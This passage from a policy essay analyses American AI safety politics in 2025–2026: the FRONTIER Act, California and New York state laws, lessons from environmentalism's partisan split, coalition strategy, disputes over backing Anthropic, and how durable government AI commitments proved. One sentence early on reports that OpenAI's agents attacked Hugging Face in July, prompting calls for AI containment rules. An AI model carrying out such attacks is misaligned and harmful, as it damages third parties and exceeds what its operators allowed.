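Whittlestone expected that a "stunning new capability" or a prominent failure might revive interest in AI safety, citing cyberattacks on infrastructure as an example of a coming threat. Mythos and the July break-ins fit her forecast well. Leicht had warned against relying on such an event because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, and it was partly luck that the warning in 2026 was milder.

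Advocates and their allies in Congress had proposals ready. The FRONTIER Act took its rules for developers from Obernolte and Trahan's larger draft. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, responded by asking for a committee vote in September and new provisions on containing AI systems. This fits Kingdon's model of a policy window.

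But the White House moved faster than Congress, as it had in 2023. By the end of September, Trump had his order on testing and the companies' accord, while the bill had not passed. The accord's outside auditors resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, so some ideas prepared in advance may have spread without the bill becoming law.

Advocates can also try to improve a measure that a crisis has produced. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposed that research centres with existing defence contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. The proposal is fairly modest, since federal agencies would still make the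 final decision.

### Leicht's warning about state laws

Leicht's advice on state laws has held up less well than his other advice. In February 2025 he told advocates not to prepare for another fight like SB 1047 and doubted that legislation outside the main centres of power could have much effect. But by the end of that year, California and New York had enacted what are still the main binding American rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

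The state laws also gave companies a reason to accept federal rules. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht described the Great American AI Act as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, offered in exchange for preemption. He liked the draft, even though it built on laws he had advised against.

Leicht was right about some of the drawbacks of state legislation, which helped provoke Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores. He had also warned that opponents would blame safety advocates for the worst parts of broader AI bills. Something similar happened in December 2025, when Trump issued an order that threatened state AI laws in general and named Colorado's law on discrimination. But SB 53, a narrow bill based on what companies already did, survived and turned out to be much safer politically than Leicht expected.

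### What happened to environmental policy

The history of American environmentalism shows how a movement can lose support in one party. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, found that in 1990 more than 70 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next twenty years, Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly the same. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws before this split. After it, presidents from the two parties repeatedly joined and left climate agreements.

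*Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of Heninger's study, attributes the partisan split over environmentalism mostly to individual decisions. Climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. They also suffered damaging defeats over badly designed measures, such as a 1993 energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries.

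In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger draws several lessons for other movements. Advocates should:

- build relationships with politicians, staff and think tanks in both parties, and keep trying after one party turns hostile
- avoid proposing flawed bills that are likely to lose
- stay out of controversies unrelated to their main goal
- work on local issues, where party loyalties matter less
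- tell the public and politicians honestly how uncertain they are

Heninger admits that learning too much from one case is risky, and he blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists. His case supports only part of the usual advice to seek allies wherever possible, because a group that takes up its allies' other causes may drive away people who agree with it about AI.

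AI had begun to follow a similar course. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, an academic study of AI policy, reports that the parties cooperated broadly until about 2022 and have had fewer opportunities to do so since. But in late 2026 Newsweek still found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress held similar positions on AI safety on average, so the parties are much less divided over AI than over the environment.

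### Coalitions that agree on what to stop

The alliance that defeated the ten-year moratorium in 2025 included child safety groups, unions, conservative populists and AI safety advocates. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes conservative worries about copyright, children, unemployment and theology. The allied groups could agree to protect state laws without agreeing on what a federal law should require.

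When Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise draft, prominent safety groups rejected it because of preemption, Leicht writes in *The Flood*. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements included little about the draft's safety provisions. Roll Call reported that another safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

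Leicht thinks the groups chose to run the campaign because they expected a better offer if they waited and because they needed to keep allies who would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier models. He fears that such attacks teach politicians not to propose compromises.

So far, waiting has brought the groups better offers, first with the FRONTIER Act and then in the Senate talks. But none had become law by December, so whether waiting works depends on what the next Congress does.

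Leicht also opposed building a mass movement, arguing in September 2025 that AI safety was a poor fit for a broad coalition, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The article found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, data centre protesters and researchers worried about superintelligence.

Protests about AI itself have remained small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd in San Francisco that would have fitted in a couple of train carriages. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI. Advocates who want ordinary voters to join them have good reason to reject such violence clearly, because opponents can use one attack to discredit the rest of the movement.

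### Whether to back the more responsible developers

Advocates also disagree about whether to work with companies that seem more careful than their competitors. The main example is Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and gave Public First Action $40 million. When a frontier developer supports a rule, others have a harder time claiming that nobody could comply with it. Advocates who favor working with such companies may also think that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it matters who gets there first.

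*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, calls cooperation with AI companies "appeasement". It asks whether companies that fought even SB 1047 would ever accept a worthwhile policy. This argument is stronger against OpenAI, Google and Meta than against Anthropic, which cautiously approved of the final bill.

The dispute became more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Next Web reported that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but some signatories wanted faster AI development, so they did not all want the same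 alternative.

Relying on Anthropic is politically risky too, because opponents such as David Sacks can present safety rules as the company's own project. However, a ban or a general pause would go much further than any measure politicians have passed so far. The two camps can still support some of the same laws, since SB 53 applies to Anthropic as well.

Political spending on AI is about to grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicted that employees made rich when their companies went public would spend some of their money on politics. Some of these donors want to entrust the technology to the leading companies, some want the government to nationalise them, and others favour a pause. Leicht would rather they fund many competing groups than one network with one strategy, which he argues would give opponents a single target, as happened when both sides spent heavily on Bores's race. But if the groups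 make different demands, a politician could choose the weakest.

### What lasted after a change of leader

| Commitment | Legal form | Money | Main protector | After a change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summits | Promise by host governments | Each host's own | Sunak | Continued with a different agenda |
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Agencies' existing budgets | Biden | Revoked on Trump's first day |
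| Companies' testing promises of 2023 | Companies' word | None from Congress | The companies | No known withdrawals by March 2025 |
| US testing centre | Commerce Department decision | About $10 million a year | Companies and members of both parties | Kept, but renamed, narrowed and later stopped from publishing |
| UK institute | Ministerial decision | £100 million at first, then funding promised until 2030 | Conservative and Labour ministers | Kept, renamed and given more money |
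| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | Commission's budget | European Parliament and national governments | No comparable change of leader, but kept when other rules slipped |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | State agencies' budgets | Newsom and the legislature | Untested until a new governor takes office in January 2027 |

The British and American institutes had equally weak legal foundations. The British one did better mainly because it had more money and more consistent support from ministers.

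### Whether support should be hard to reverse

Elected governments should be free to change policy, and efforts to make support last can limit that freedom. Trump had campaigned on cancelling Biden's order, so voters who disliked it got the change they had voted for.

A durable rule can also be a bad one. If Congress had written the computing threshold from Biden's order into law in 2023, it might have been stuck with that rough measure for years, as California still is under SB 53.

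Most advocates want an ordinary statute, which a later majority can repeal. Repeal would require debate and recorded votes instead of one signature. Legislators can also schedule a review. The AI Security and Innovation Act authorises money only until 2032, and the draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) lets the commerce secretary study whether the centre should move or become a separate agency. If he conducts the study, he must send it to Congress with recommendations on the centre's powers and funding.

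This reply works less well for stronger protections, such as the fixed terms and independent budgets that Lewis studied, because they make it harder for an elected president to steer an agency. Such protections are easier to justify for a body that only measures risks than for one that can block products, because a new government can keep the measurements and still choose a different policy.

Leicht concedes that shaping policy around the views of newly rich AI employees may look undemocratic and elitist. He answers that their donations will arrive anyway and will do less harm if they are spread widely. That may be true, but it does not justify giving those donors so much influence.

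Opponents of safety rules have wanted lasting policies too. The ten-year moratorium would have bound the states whoever their voters elected in the meantime.
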